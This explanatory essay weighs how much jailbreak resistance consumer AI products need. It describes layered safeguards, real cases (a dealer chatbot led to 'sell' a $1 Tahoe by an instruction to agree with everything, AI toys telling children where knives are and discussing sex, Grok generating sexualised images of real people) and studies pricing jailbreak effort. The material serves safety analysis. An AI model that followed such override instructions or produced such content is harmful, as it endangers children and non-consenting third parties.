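# How much jailbreak resistance a consumer AI product needs

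## What jailbreak resistance is, and why it comes in degrees

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI system to produce output that its safeguards should block. Safeguards are the measures a company takes against misuse, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or closing the accounts of people who abuse it. Jailbreak resistance is how much time, money or skill an attacker needs to get past these safeguards. Companies that sell AI products have to decide how much resistance is enough, and the right amount varies widely between products.

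Jailbreaks differ widely in how much harm they can cause. If a customer tricks a supermarket's recipe assistant into swearing and posts a screenshot, the supermarket is briefly embarrassed and changes the settings. A person with a grudge might instead trick a general-purpose assistant into helping, step by step, to grow and spread a dangerous pathogen, which could kill people who have never used the product. The two prompts might even look alike. Accounts of jailbreaks often group minor and serious harms together. Communications of the ACM's *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, for example, lists swear words, leaks of personal information and instructions for illegal acts in a single sentence.

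### What counts as a jailbreak

Whether something is a jailbreak depends on what the company set out to block. For example, getting Claude to reveal its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts) is not a jailbreak, because Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, does not try to prevent it and publishes the prompt itself.

A product can also do harm when nobody has tricked it. Chicago Policy Review's *AI mishaps are warning signs we can’t ignore* (2026) discusses how Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and produced obscene deepfakes, though no line of its code specified either. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* quotes an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok made about three million sexualised images, some 23,000 of them featuring children. The group extrapolated these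 figures from a sample of 20,000 images. At that volume, most users presumably just asked for them. More jailbreak resistance would have changed little, because Grok was not blocking plain requests.

Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unlock. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a single method that unlocks most harmful requests in a whole subject area, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explain why universal jailbreaks worry developers more when the attacker is not an expert. Someone without scientific training cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, so the answers have to be reliable. Making a weapon takes many steps, so a single answer helps little, and the method has to work on nearly every question. The answers also have to be detailed and specific, because general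 knowledge is not enough to carry out a laboratory procedure.

A test for universal jailbreaks has to specify how many harmful requests count as "most". In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic set attackers a harder test. They invited 405 people to extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a guarded model. Nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and the best attempt got six answered in detail similar to the unguarded model's. Attackers still obtained some harmful information, so whether the system held depends on how strict the standard is.

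### One request and the safeguards it meets

Before a user asks a general assistant how to make a pathogen spread more easily, the company has already decided who may use which version of the system. Ordinary accounts get the version with full safeguards. Anthropic said in 2025 that it exempts some customers from its classifiers after checking by hand that the organisation is legitimate, follows its policies and handles information securely. These checks keep anonymous strangers away from the less guarded version, but they don't stop a vetted employee who turns malicious. Thieves can also steal logins, which is one reason Anthropic pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for leaked credentials.

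The request then reaches an input classifier. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks harmful ones. This one stops the plainly worded request. In the design Sharma and colleagues describe, it also stops requests written to get an answer past later checks. But it can miss a request that looks innocent.

The next layer is the model itself, which the developer has trained to decline certain requests. Refusal training handles blunt questions from unskilled users but does less well against disguised ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests on the company's own set of jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, while its successor, Astra, refused 91.5%. That is a large improvement, but it still leaves about one request in twelve for the other layers to stop.

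If the model starts to answer, an output classifier checks the text as it appears. The version Sharma and colleagues built estimates after every token (a word or piece of a word) how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and cuts the answer off once that score passes a threshold. This catches harmful answers to requests that looked harmless. In automated tests using jailbreak attempts kept out of the classifiers' training, the model with classifiers refused over 95% of the attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without them. What the user sees after a block varies. When a request to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is flagged, Anthropic passes it to a weaker model and tells the user.

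The remaining layers work after the conversation. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days so that its staff can find attacks spread over many requests that might each look harmless alone. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of risky requests when an account looks dangerous, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). A company can also ban such an account. These measures come too late to stop the first harmful answer, but they may well stop later ones. A banned user can open a new account unless the company checks identities.

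Sharma and colleagues compare such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. Suppose refusal training lets through one disguised request in ten and the classifiers let through one in twenty. If the two fail independently, one request in two hundred gets past both. An attacker who makes two hundred independent attempts then has about a 63% chance of at least one success, and a skilled attacker, who learns from each refusal, will do better. But two hundred blocked requests about pathogens from one account are hard to overlook, so the slow layers at the end can catch an attacker who keeps trying to get past the fast layers at the front.

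Implementation errors can also weaken jailbreak resistance. During the test with the ten weapons questions, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a bug that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

Because classifiers make mistakes, a developer can set them to block some requests that are probably harmless so they miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of requests the safety margin, and says the company made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Many jailbreaks only get answers to requests within the margin, so they count as successes for whoever found them but yield little an attacker could use. The margin also causes false refusals, which are blocks on honest users' harmless requests.

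### Why effort is the thing to ask about

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. This is an unproven judgement from experience, and Anthropic has an interest in not being held to perfection, but the record so far supports it. The practical question, according to Mrinank Sharma, the first author of the classifier paper, is "How much effort would it take to get one of these jailbreaks through?"

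When a jailbreak takes more effort, some attackers give up or try a less protected product, and the company has more time to respond to the rest. Anthropic's stated aim for Fable 5 was to make any remaining universal jailbreak take enough time and effort that the company could detect it and step in before anyone used it at scale. An attacker who fails for weeks before finding a jailbreak leaves weeks of evidence for the monitoring layers, which have almost none if the first attempt works.

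Resistance varies between products: FAR.AI found that the cost of breaking four leading models differed by more than a hundredfold. It varies within a single product as well. AISI's testers had a jailbreak for single questions about software vulnerabilities in Fable 5 within a few hours, SC Media reported, and after about two days had extended it to attacks involving several steps. They did not get the model through a complete, long attack. So the same product, in the same week, had given way for one purpose and held for another. (AISI cautioned that its testing window was too compressed for these times to serve as a comparison with other models.)

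This partly explains why outsiders hear conflicting accounts of how hard models are to break. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies complains that it looks very easy on social media and perhaps very hard in company papers. Both impressions can be accurate if the screenshots on social media show single bad answers and the papers count universal jailbreaks.

### The product and the model beneath it

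An AI product is a trained model together with its safeguards, instructions and interface. An attacker who jailbreaks the product gains access to capabilities the model already has. For example, Anthropic offers one model as two products. Claude Fable 5 is for the general public and has strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted and is for a small group that defends software and infrastructure. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards would give an attacker something close to Mythos 5.

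The elaborate prompting used in a jailbreak can make a model's answers worse. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* measured this loss for 28 jailbreaks on five benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger one, lost 7.7% with maximum reasoning. Jailbreaking a stronger model therefore gives an attacker more capable help, because the model starts out more capable and loses less of its performance.

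A product that gives no harmful answers may have good safeguards, or its underlying model may be unable to produce such answers. A jailbreak would be dangerous only in the first case, but companies can't tell which case they have by testing only the finished product. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* therefore argues that companies should test their systems both with and without safeguards.

Responsibility often divides along the same line. The developer trains the model, and the deployer builds a product on it. OpenAI and Anthropic do both, whereas the supermarket with the recipe assistant is only a deployer. It writes the instructions that keep the assistant on the subject of food, decides whether customers need an account, and may add a filter for bad language. The developer handles refusal training, and often the classifiers and part of the monitoring. A customer who makes the assistant swear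 has got past the supermarket's instructions but may still be far from getting an answer about pathogens, because the developer's safeguards remain in place. If the supermarket had instead downloaded a capable model with its refusals removed, nothing further would stop the customer, so a deployer needs to know which safeguards come with its model.

### Two opening positions

Van hamme says in *Jailbreaking*, a post for the security company Blue41, that companies do not care about jailbreaks, and thinks they are mostly right not to. Van hamme argues that attackers take the easiest route, which is to download an open model that someone has already stripped of its refusals. Removing the refusals takes work only once, whereas a jailbreak needs constant repair as the developer patches it. Van hamme adds that a jailbroken chatbot offers little that search engines and textbooks do not.

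Company behaviour partly fits this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for outsiders to report security flaws. But OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that concern weapons of mass destruction, so at most they are indifferent to other jailbreaks. Companies may also ignore jailbreaks for worse reasons than a calculation of risk. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a company might leave a report unanswered for fear that a record of it would help someone sue.

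Van hamme expected the argument to fail as models improved, and it now fails for the strongest ones. OpenAI now says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, which a textbook cannot do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking. The argument still holds for the recipe assistant and for any other product whose model is no more capable than one anyone can download for free.

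The opposing view is that every jailbreak, however trivial its output, is a sign that developers do not control what they build. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* makes this argument about flagrant requests, such as one for a nerve agent recipe. The model has enough information to recognise that people disapprove of answering, its training never rewarded such answers, and companies have strong commercial and legal reasons to fix the problem, yet jailbreaks continue. The post concludes that training has not made a simple rule against helping with serious harm part of how the model decides what to do. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, from MIRI, a research institute long worried about superintelligent AI, quotes OpenAI's 2023 admission that it had no solution for controlling such a system. On this view, a swearing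 chatbot matters because the same weakness could do great damage in a more powerful system.

The argument's weak step is its claim about incentives. If all companies were trying equally hard, persistent jailbreaks would suggest that they can't solve the problem, but a hundredfold difference in the cost of jailbreaking leading models suggests that some companies are trying less hard. Better products wouldn't refute the argument either, because much of the recent gain comes from classifiers outside the model, which can make a product far harder to jailbreak while the model itself remains as easy to jailbreak as before. The argument is about what future systems might do, so a company can accept all of it without spending more to stop its recipe assistant from swearing.

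A company deciding how much jailbreak resistance a product needs has to weigh how much harm a jailbreak could do, how much effort an attacker would need, and how much the safeguards would burden the company and its honest users.

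## Judging what a successful jailbreak could do

A company can estimate the stakes of a jailbreak by assuming it has already succeeded, then asking who would get hurt, how badly, how likely that is, and whether anyone could repair the damage. How hard the jailbreak was to find is a separate matter.

The mildest harms fall on the company, such as an embarrassing screenshot or a dispute with a customer who insists on a discount the chatbot made up. Others fall on the user, such as a child who follows dangerous advice. Third parties can suffer too, such as a woman whose photograph a stranger uses to generate a fake nude. She never agreed to anything and may not know the product exists. A few products could help someone harm the public through a cyberattack on a hospital or, at the extreme, a pathogen.

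A company bears the full harm of its own embarrassment, but a stranger's humiliation harms it only if a court, a regulator or its customers hold it responsible. An estimate that starts from the company's own losses will therefore be too low for the people least able to protect themselves.

### The one-dollar car

A well-known example of the mildest kind happened in 2023 at Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealer whose website had a sales chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. A programmer named White saw the label "powered by ChatGPT" and wondered how general the chatbot was. White asked it for a Python script, and it wrote one, according to a Business Insider story in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures. White's screenshots spread, and other visitors began testing the chatbot too. One of them, Chris Bakke, told it to agree with anything the customer said and to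 end each answer by calling it a legally binding offer, according to another story in the database. The chatbot then accepted an offer of one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe.

White needed only a plain request, not a jailbreak. Bakke's instruction was a jailbreak in a loose sense, but it took no skill, and the chatbot seems to have had little in place to stop it. But when staff at the car magazine Motor1 tried the same trick on Ford dealers' chatbots, they failed (*We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots*).

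The offer was not legally binding, and nobody got a car. The dealer took the chatbot down after some ridicule. A customer who innocently relied on a wrong price would probably have had a better complaint than one who dictated the terms as a joke. The dealer could have foreseen the problem by asking the chatbot a few off-topic questions before launch.

### What lowers the ceiling

The Python script matters more than the car for judging stakes because it shows what the underlying model could do. The dealer had bought a tool for selling cars, but the model could write software and, as Futurism reported, explain the Communist Manifesto. Often only a few sentences of instructions restrict a model to a product's purpose, and once a jailbreak overrides them, only the model developer's own safeguards limit the attacker. With GPT-4 in 2023, that was fairly harmless. If a supplier replaced it with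 one of today's strongest models, the stakes would rise even if the dealer's website stayed the same.

A limit on a product reduces the worst a successful jailbreak could do only if it still holds when the model does everything the attacker wants. Restricting the product to prewritten answers is one such limit. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US consumer group PIRG, describes Hello Barbie, a talking doll that Mattel sold in 2015. The doll sent a child's words to a server, which chose the most relevant reply from thousands of scripted lines, so nothing the child said could make the doll say a line that nobody had written. The doll was also much worse at conversation than a modern chatbot, and Mattel eventually withdrew it over hacking and privacy concerns, which scripted lines don't address. A supermarket's recipe assistant would be limited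 in the same way if it could only pick recipes from the supermarket's own database, but not if it were merely instructed to talk about food.

Withholding tools also limits the harm a jailbreak can do. The dealer's chatbot could promise the car, but a person still had to hand it over. A jailbroken assistant that can issue refunds, send email or run code can do harm before anyone reads what it wrote.

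A smaller model reduces the maximum harm a jailbreak could do because it is less capable, and small models also tend to lose more of their ability when someone jailbreaks them. But this only helps against harms that take skill, since a child could learn where people keep knives from almost any model.

If a product caps its answers at a few sentences, someone who wants a long laboratory procedure can ask for it a few sentences at a time. The cap then mostly adds effort, unless the product also restricts the number of requests or forgets earlier ones. Miko 3, a small robot that Murray and colleagues tested, kept almost nothing in memory between prompts in its ordinary mode. They point out that this makes the toy less engaging but leaves fewer ways for unsuitable subjects to come up. Limited memory can't prevent a harmful answer to a single question, though. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative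 Tendencies’* (2026) reports on tests by Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media for children. When a tester posing as a child asked Miko 3 for a good place to jump from, it answered "Your roof or a window" and added a reminder to be safe.

### A teddy bear with an adult model inside

Murray and colleagues bought four AI toys in 2025 and fully tested three. The worst performer was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless the owner chose another model. Kumma told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags when asked, though it sometimes also advised them to ask an adult. With a model from the French company Mistral selected, it gave step-by-step directions for lighting a match, so the owner's choice of model could affect how the toy might harm a child.

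Getting a toy to discuss sex took more persistence. All three toys tended to deflect sexual questions early in a conversation. But in sessions lasting from ten minutes to an hour, Kumma discussed sex in explicit detail and brought up ideas the researchers had not mentioned. The researchers had raised the subject first, and they concede that a child is unlikely to ask the same questions in the same way.

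The toy talked about knives and matches without a jailbreak. The sexual conversations are harder to classify, because the researchers used no trick but kept pushing until the safeguards failed. Another toy, Curio's Grok (a stuffed rocket unrelated to xAI's chatbot), refused most of the questions about dangerous objects, and its safeguards held in long conversations. Both toys appear to rely at least partly on OpenAI's models, so the difference probably came from the toymakers' own safeguards.

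A child using the toy would be the one harmed. The testers were adults, so their conversations show what the toys would tell a child but not how often children have been harmed. That is still enough to estimate the stakes. A four-year-old can't be expected to discount bad advice from a teddy bear, and such a toy may be one of the first ways young children get information from the internet.

OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use its own chatbot, and in August 2025 it acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A toymaker who read both statements had good warning of what PIRG found a few months later. OpenAI had policies requiring companies that use its models to protect minors, and told the researchers that it monitors for violations. But it suspended FoloToy only after PIRG reported the bear, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer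 and child advocacy groups warn* (2025).

FoloToy then changed the toy after what Combs (2025) describes as an internal safety audit. About a month after PIRG's report, Kumma was on sale again, and PIRG found that it no longer explained matches or sexual kinks, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. The quick repair suggests that the company could have built better safeguards from the start. European rules for high-risk AI systems in products such as toys will not start until 2 August 2028, according to *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, a European Commission press release.

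### A scale for severity

A company needs to know how serious a jailbreak is, as well as who would suffer, to decide which of two to fix first. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale for this purpose, soon after a jailbreak of Fable 5 whose severity was disputed, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). The scale covers only jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. It has five bands, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each band to be several times more serious than the one below.

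A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing that available tools don't already offer | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the method works on | A single vulnerability | Many different kinds of attack |
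| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to get from the method to a working attack | The user does most of the work and needs to be good at prompting | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the method | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

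A jailbreak scores higher on capability gain if its output would help a professional hacker and not just a beginner. It scores higher on ease of weaponization if the attacker needs less skill with AI models to use it. A jailbreak that produces excellent attacks, but only for someone who has spent years learning to prompt, therefore scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Unreliable output also lowers capability gain. If a method yields twenty supposed vulnerabilities and only two are real, picking out those two takes the expert judgement that the model was supposed to replace.

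The sum of the four scores gives a provisional band. Adding is reasonable if each extra point on an axis also stands for a multiple, because adding logarithms multiplies the underlying quantities. A jailbreak that is ten times as broad and ten times as easy to find would then be a hundred times as serious. A sum of points can't represent zero capability gain, so if the gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy and public it is.

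Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, picks out an example from each end of the CJS scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, while a standard database attack found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

Assessors may raise the band above the calculated one, but may not lower it. Anthropic gives several reasons for raising it. A narrow, unreliable method might still find a critical, unknown flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak might exploit something so basic to the model that a fix will take a long time, or it might combine with other known jailbreaks into something worse. The rule against lowering the band is sensible because a company that grades its own product has a motive to excuse a bad score. But the rule offers limited protection, because the company also chooses the scores on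 the four axes, and taking a point off capability gain has much the same effect as lowering the final band.

### The moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in very widely used logging software. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool or model could, they would have gained a way into a vast number of systems, and the jailbreak would rate as serious. A jailbreak that got the same finding from a present-day model would rate CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is zero.

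A severity rating therefore needs a date. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, notes the same difficulty in setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, because what is advanced today may become common defensive practice. A company that set its level of protection a year ago may now be blocking things that any free model will do, which hinders honest users and benefits no one. Or it may have upgraded its model since then and be protecting far more dangerous abilities with safeguards that suited the old one.

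Anthropic already applies this reasoning to what it blocks. Fable 5's classifiers should stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. If many models can find a flaw, Anthropic would rather let Fable 5 find it too, so that defenders can fix it.

The baseline also includes other companies' mistakes. If one developer releases a powerful model with no safeguards, jailbreaks of every other developer's models provide less capability gain in that area, so their ratings fall even as the world becomes more dangerous. The lower ratings correctly reflect how much each company's own jailbreak adds. But if all companies judge jailbreaks only by what they add, the least careful company sets the standard for the rest.

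### What the scale would miss in a consumer product

The scale gives an absurd result when applied to the teddy bear. Any adult already knows where people keep matches, so the capability gain from telling someone is zero and the scoring stops. Anthropic designed the scale for cyberattacks, and a company would have to change it before using it for a consumer product.

One problem with the scale is that it compares a jailbreak's output with the tools an attacker already has, but a five-year-old has no such tools. Measuring the gain against what the product's users know and can do would fix this, and Kumma's answers would then count as a gain.

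A deeper problem is that a cyber jailbreak produces a tool, such as an exploit, that someone still has to use, but the output of a toy or an image generator can do harm directly, such as by frightening a child or showing someone in a fake nude photograph. The number of victims, the severity of the harm to each and the chance of undoing it then matter a great deal, but none of them has its own axis. Ordinary crime is not covered either. Fable 5's cyber classifiers exclude fraud and scams that involve no malware, though Anthropic covers some of the excluded subjects with separate classifiers. Helping a swindler write to pensioners may be one of the more likely harms from a consumer assistant.

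Sexual images of real people are the hardest test, because even a corrected baseline gives the wrong answer. Tools for making them are easy to get. In *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, Mantzarlis (2026) found that nine of the ten most visited sites for undressing people in photographs were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the ban took effect. The sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October. When the investigators uploaded an AI-generated picture of a person, none of the ten sites rejected it for its content, and six showed a nude result for free. Against this baseline, a mainstream chatbot that makes the same pictures adds almost no capability.

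Each new picture harms its victim, even if other websites could have produced it. Capability gain is a better measure of risk for determined attackers, who will find another tool if one product refuses. Many people who misuse a consumer product are probably less determined. Someone who would never look for a nudifier site may still type a cruel request under a photograph if the button is already there. The convenience then causes harm that would not otherwise have happened, so a company can't excuse itself by pointing to worse websites.

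### Grok's images of real people

xAI's Grok put that convenience inside a social network. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could have Grok alter photographs of real people by typing a short request, and the results spread on the same platform. The research group AI Forensics studied images from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok in the last week of December. Computer Weekly reports that 53% contained people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of these were people presenting as women. Nobody needed a jailbreak. The victims were third parties, including children, and they had little hope of retrieving pictures that others could copy and share.

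Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues convincingly that X should have foreseen the harm Grok caused. The Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. X had produced three of these assessments, and none mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, although Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. X underestimated the potential harm partly because its assessments left out Grok.

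Regulators reacted quickly but have been slow to finish. Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. X then announced measures to stop Grok from editing images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools* notes that the restriction applied only where such images are illegal. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found sexualised deepfakes still on the Grok platform. The finding shows how long such images can stay up, but it doesn't by itself prove that the restriction failed, since hosting old images is different from making new ones.

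The British case remains open. Ofcom has narrowed it to X's duties to protect people from illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October. It has set aside the separate duties to protect children from harmful content without reaching a finding on them. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act was also still pending in early December 2026, according to Vergnolle, who doubts that Europe needed new rules more than it needed to enforce its existing ones.

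Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine for a company as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. This changes the estimate of the stakes for Grok's maker, because the company can now be fined for some of the harm to third parties.

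The ban also covers systems that were not designed to produce such images. According to the text quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), a provider breaks the law if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system, without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent them. The safeguards must also account for foreseeable misuse and correct misuse that people observe or report. While the law was under negotiation, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that providers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when someone jailbreaks their systems.

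The final wording partly reflects that position. A product that undresses people in images on request, as Grok did, clearly seems to meet the condition. One that can be jailbroken only after days of expert work probably does not, at least until someone posts the method online and anyone can repeat it. Between those cases, a provider's liability may depend on how much effort it takes to bypass its safeguards, but the wording does not specify how much is enough. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027.

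## Measuring how hard a product is to jailbreak

A company that has to show its safeguards are adequate, or that wants to compare two suppliers, needs a measure of attacker effort. Researchers most often publish the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that an attack gets answered within a fixed number of tries. This rate doesn't measure how much work the attack takes. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models that are asked for a defamatory article about a public figure. One writes it at once, and the other refuses nine times before writing it on the tenth try. If the attacker is allowed ten tries, the attack success rate is 100% for both models.

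The rate also depends on the kind of attack the testers choose. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares 15 models under single-message attacks and attacks spread over a conversation. Claude Opus 4.5's rate rose from 2.19% with single messages to 11.16% with conversations, and GPT-5.4's rose from 2.74% to 24.68%. Gemini 3 Pro's rose by more than 54 percentage points, while three Amazon models resisted the conversation attacks better than the single-message ones. Switching on reasoning mode lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's rate in the conversation test by about 45 points, so a deployer can change the result a great deal with one setting.

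### The work factor and the risk-compute curve

Computer security has an older measure, the work factor, which is the effort an attacker needs to break a system. Someone with unlimited computing power could break almost any cipher, so the people who rely on one care about whether a real attacker has the resources to break it.

Ehghaghi and colleagues apply this idea to language models by counting the arithmetic operations an attack uses. Running a model takes roughly two operations per token for each of its parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model), so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 trillion operations to process 250 tokens. The researchers add the operations used by any other part of the attack, such as a second model that writes the prompts, and by the automated judge that decides whether each answer is harmful. They count operations rather than hours or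 dollars because the count doesn't depend on the attacker's hardware.

They then allow the attack an increasing number of tries, up to ten, and plot a risk-compute curve, which shows the share of requests answered against the average computation used per request so far. They stop retrying a request once the attack succeeds. The compute to 50% risk is the average computation at which the curve first reaches half of the requests. If the curve doesn't reach half within ten tries, they record the value as infinite. Suppose the two models in the defamation example behaved on every request as they did on that one, and each try took 4 trillion operations. The compute to 50% risk would be 4 trillion operations for the first model and 40 trillion for the second.

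The researchers tested ten open models from three families. They used two standard sets of harmful requests, one of 200 and one of 100, and three classes of attack. The class that takes the fewest resources reuses stock prompts, the next uses a second model, and the one that takes the most needs a copy of the target model.

One of their clearest results concerns Tulu 3, an open model available in separate versions from each stage of its training. These are the figures for the stock prompts on the larger set of requests:

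| Version of Tulu 3 | Compute to 50% risk (trillion operations) | Success rate after ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training to follow instructions | 9.2 | 100% |
| After training on example answers | 52.4 | 50% |
| After training on preferences between answers | 40.9 | 67% |
| Final version, after training on tasks with checkable results | 25.7 | 90% |

The first round of training made the model much harder to jailbreak, but the later rounds undid more than half of that gain. The other two classes of attack showed the same pattern. Neither reached a 50% success rate against the second version, but both did against the third and fourth. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that the preference data contained few attacks, and that rewarding correct results displaced careful refusals. A developer that tests its safeguards halfway through training may release a model that is easier to jailbreak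 than the one it tested.

Extra safety training also had mixed effects. On a small Qwen model, it increased the compute needed for the stock prompts only from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion operations. It also made the most compute-intensive attack easier. That attack never reached 50% success against the original model, but reached it against the safety-trained model after 189 trillion operations.

For the safety-trained model, the compute needed to reach 50% risk varied about fivefold between kinds of harm. Harassment took the most compute to unlock, and cybercrime took the least. On the other set of requests, which has different categories, the spread was about threefold. The differences probably arise because safety training data covers some kinds of harm over three times as heavily as others. For most companies, cybercrime should be harder to unlock than harassment, because help with breaking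 into computers can usually do more damage than help with insults.

Counting operations can also mislead, because larger models use more computation per try. The most computation-heavy attack needed 20 times as much computation against a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters as against one with half a billion. But the larger model is about 14 times the size and takes about 14 times as much computation to run, so most of the increase came from running the model and only a little from stronger refusals. With stock prompts, the computation needed rose by a factor of only 2.8, and the success rate after ten tries fell slightly, from 99% to 94%.

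The models are also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and have no classifiers or monitoring around them. All of them can be broken with little compute. The most compute-intensive attack took three to ten hours to get through 200 requests on a single graphics card, or about one to three minutes per request. Someone attacking a commercial product faces other obstacles, such as fees, waiting and the risk of losing the account. The study is therefore better evidence for how to measure resistance than for how much resistance any consumer product has.

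### What it costs in dollars

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measures how hard commercial products are to jailbreak. The team assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker chose 500 more. In July 2026 they ran all 1,500 against the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, having tested Google DeepMind's a couple of weeks earlier.

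The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, the team first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it succeeded on fewer than half. The team tested the remaining combinations on 24 more requests and then on the full set of 72, where they had to meet FAR.AI's three-quarters standard for a universal jailbreak.

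| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal in at least one domain, compared with about 6% of the random attacks. The expert did not tailor the attacks to any of the models. An attacker with a little experience can therefore skip most of the searching when a product is poorly defended.

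The $58 figure is an average over all the jailbreaks found, many of which are close variations on one idea, but an attacker needs only one that works. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what a thrifty attacker would spend to find a first universal jailbreak in a given domain. The estimate is roughly the price of one attempt, times the number of combinations tried before one works, times the number of attempts per combination. The attacker tests each combination on eight requests, then tests only the promising combinations on about a hundred.

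This gives $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology, where neither model yielded a universal jailbreak. An attacker who skipped the quick screen would pay $719 to $954 for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, lists $24 for Grok's cyber domain, apparently using the simple average, while the thrifty-attacker estimate for the same domain is $206. The method of calculation can therefore change the price almost ninefold, but the ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried.

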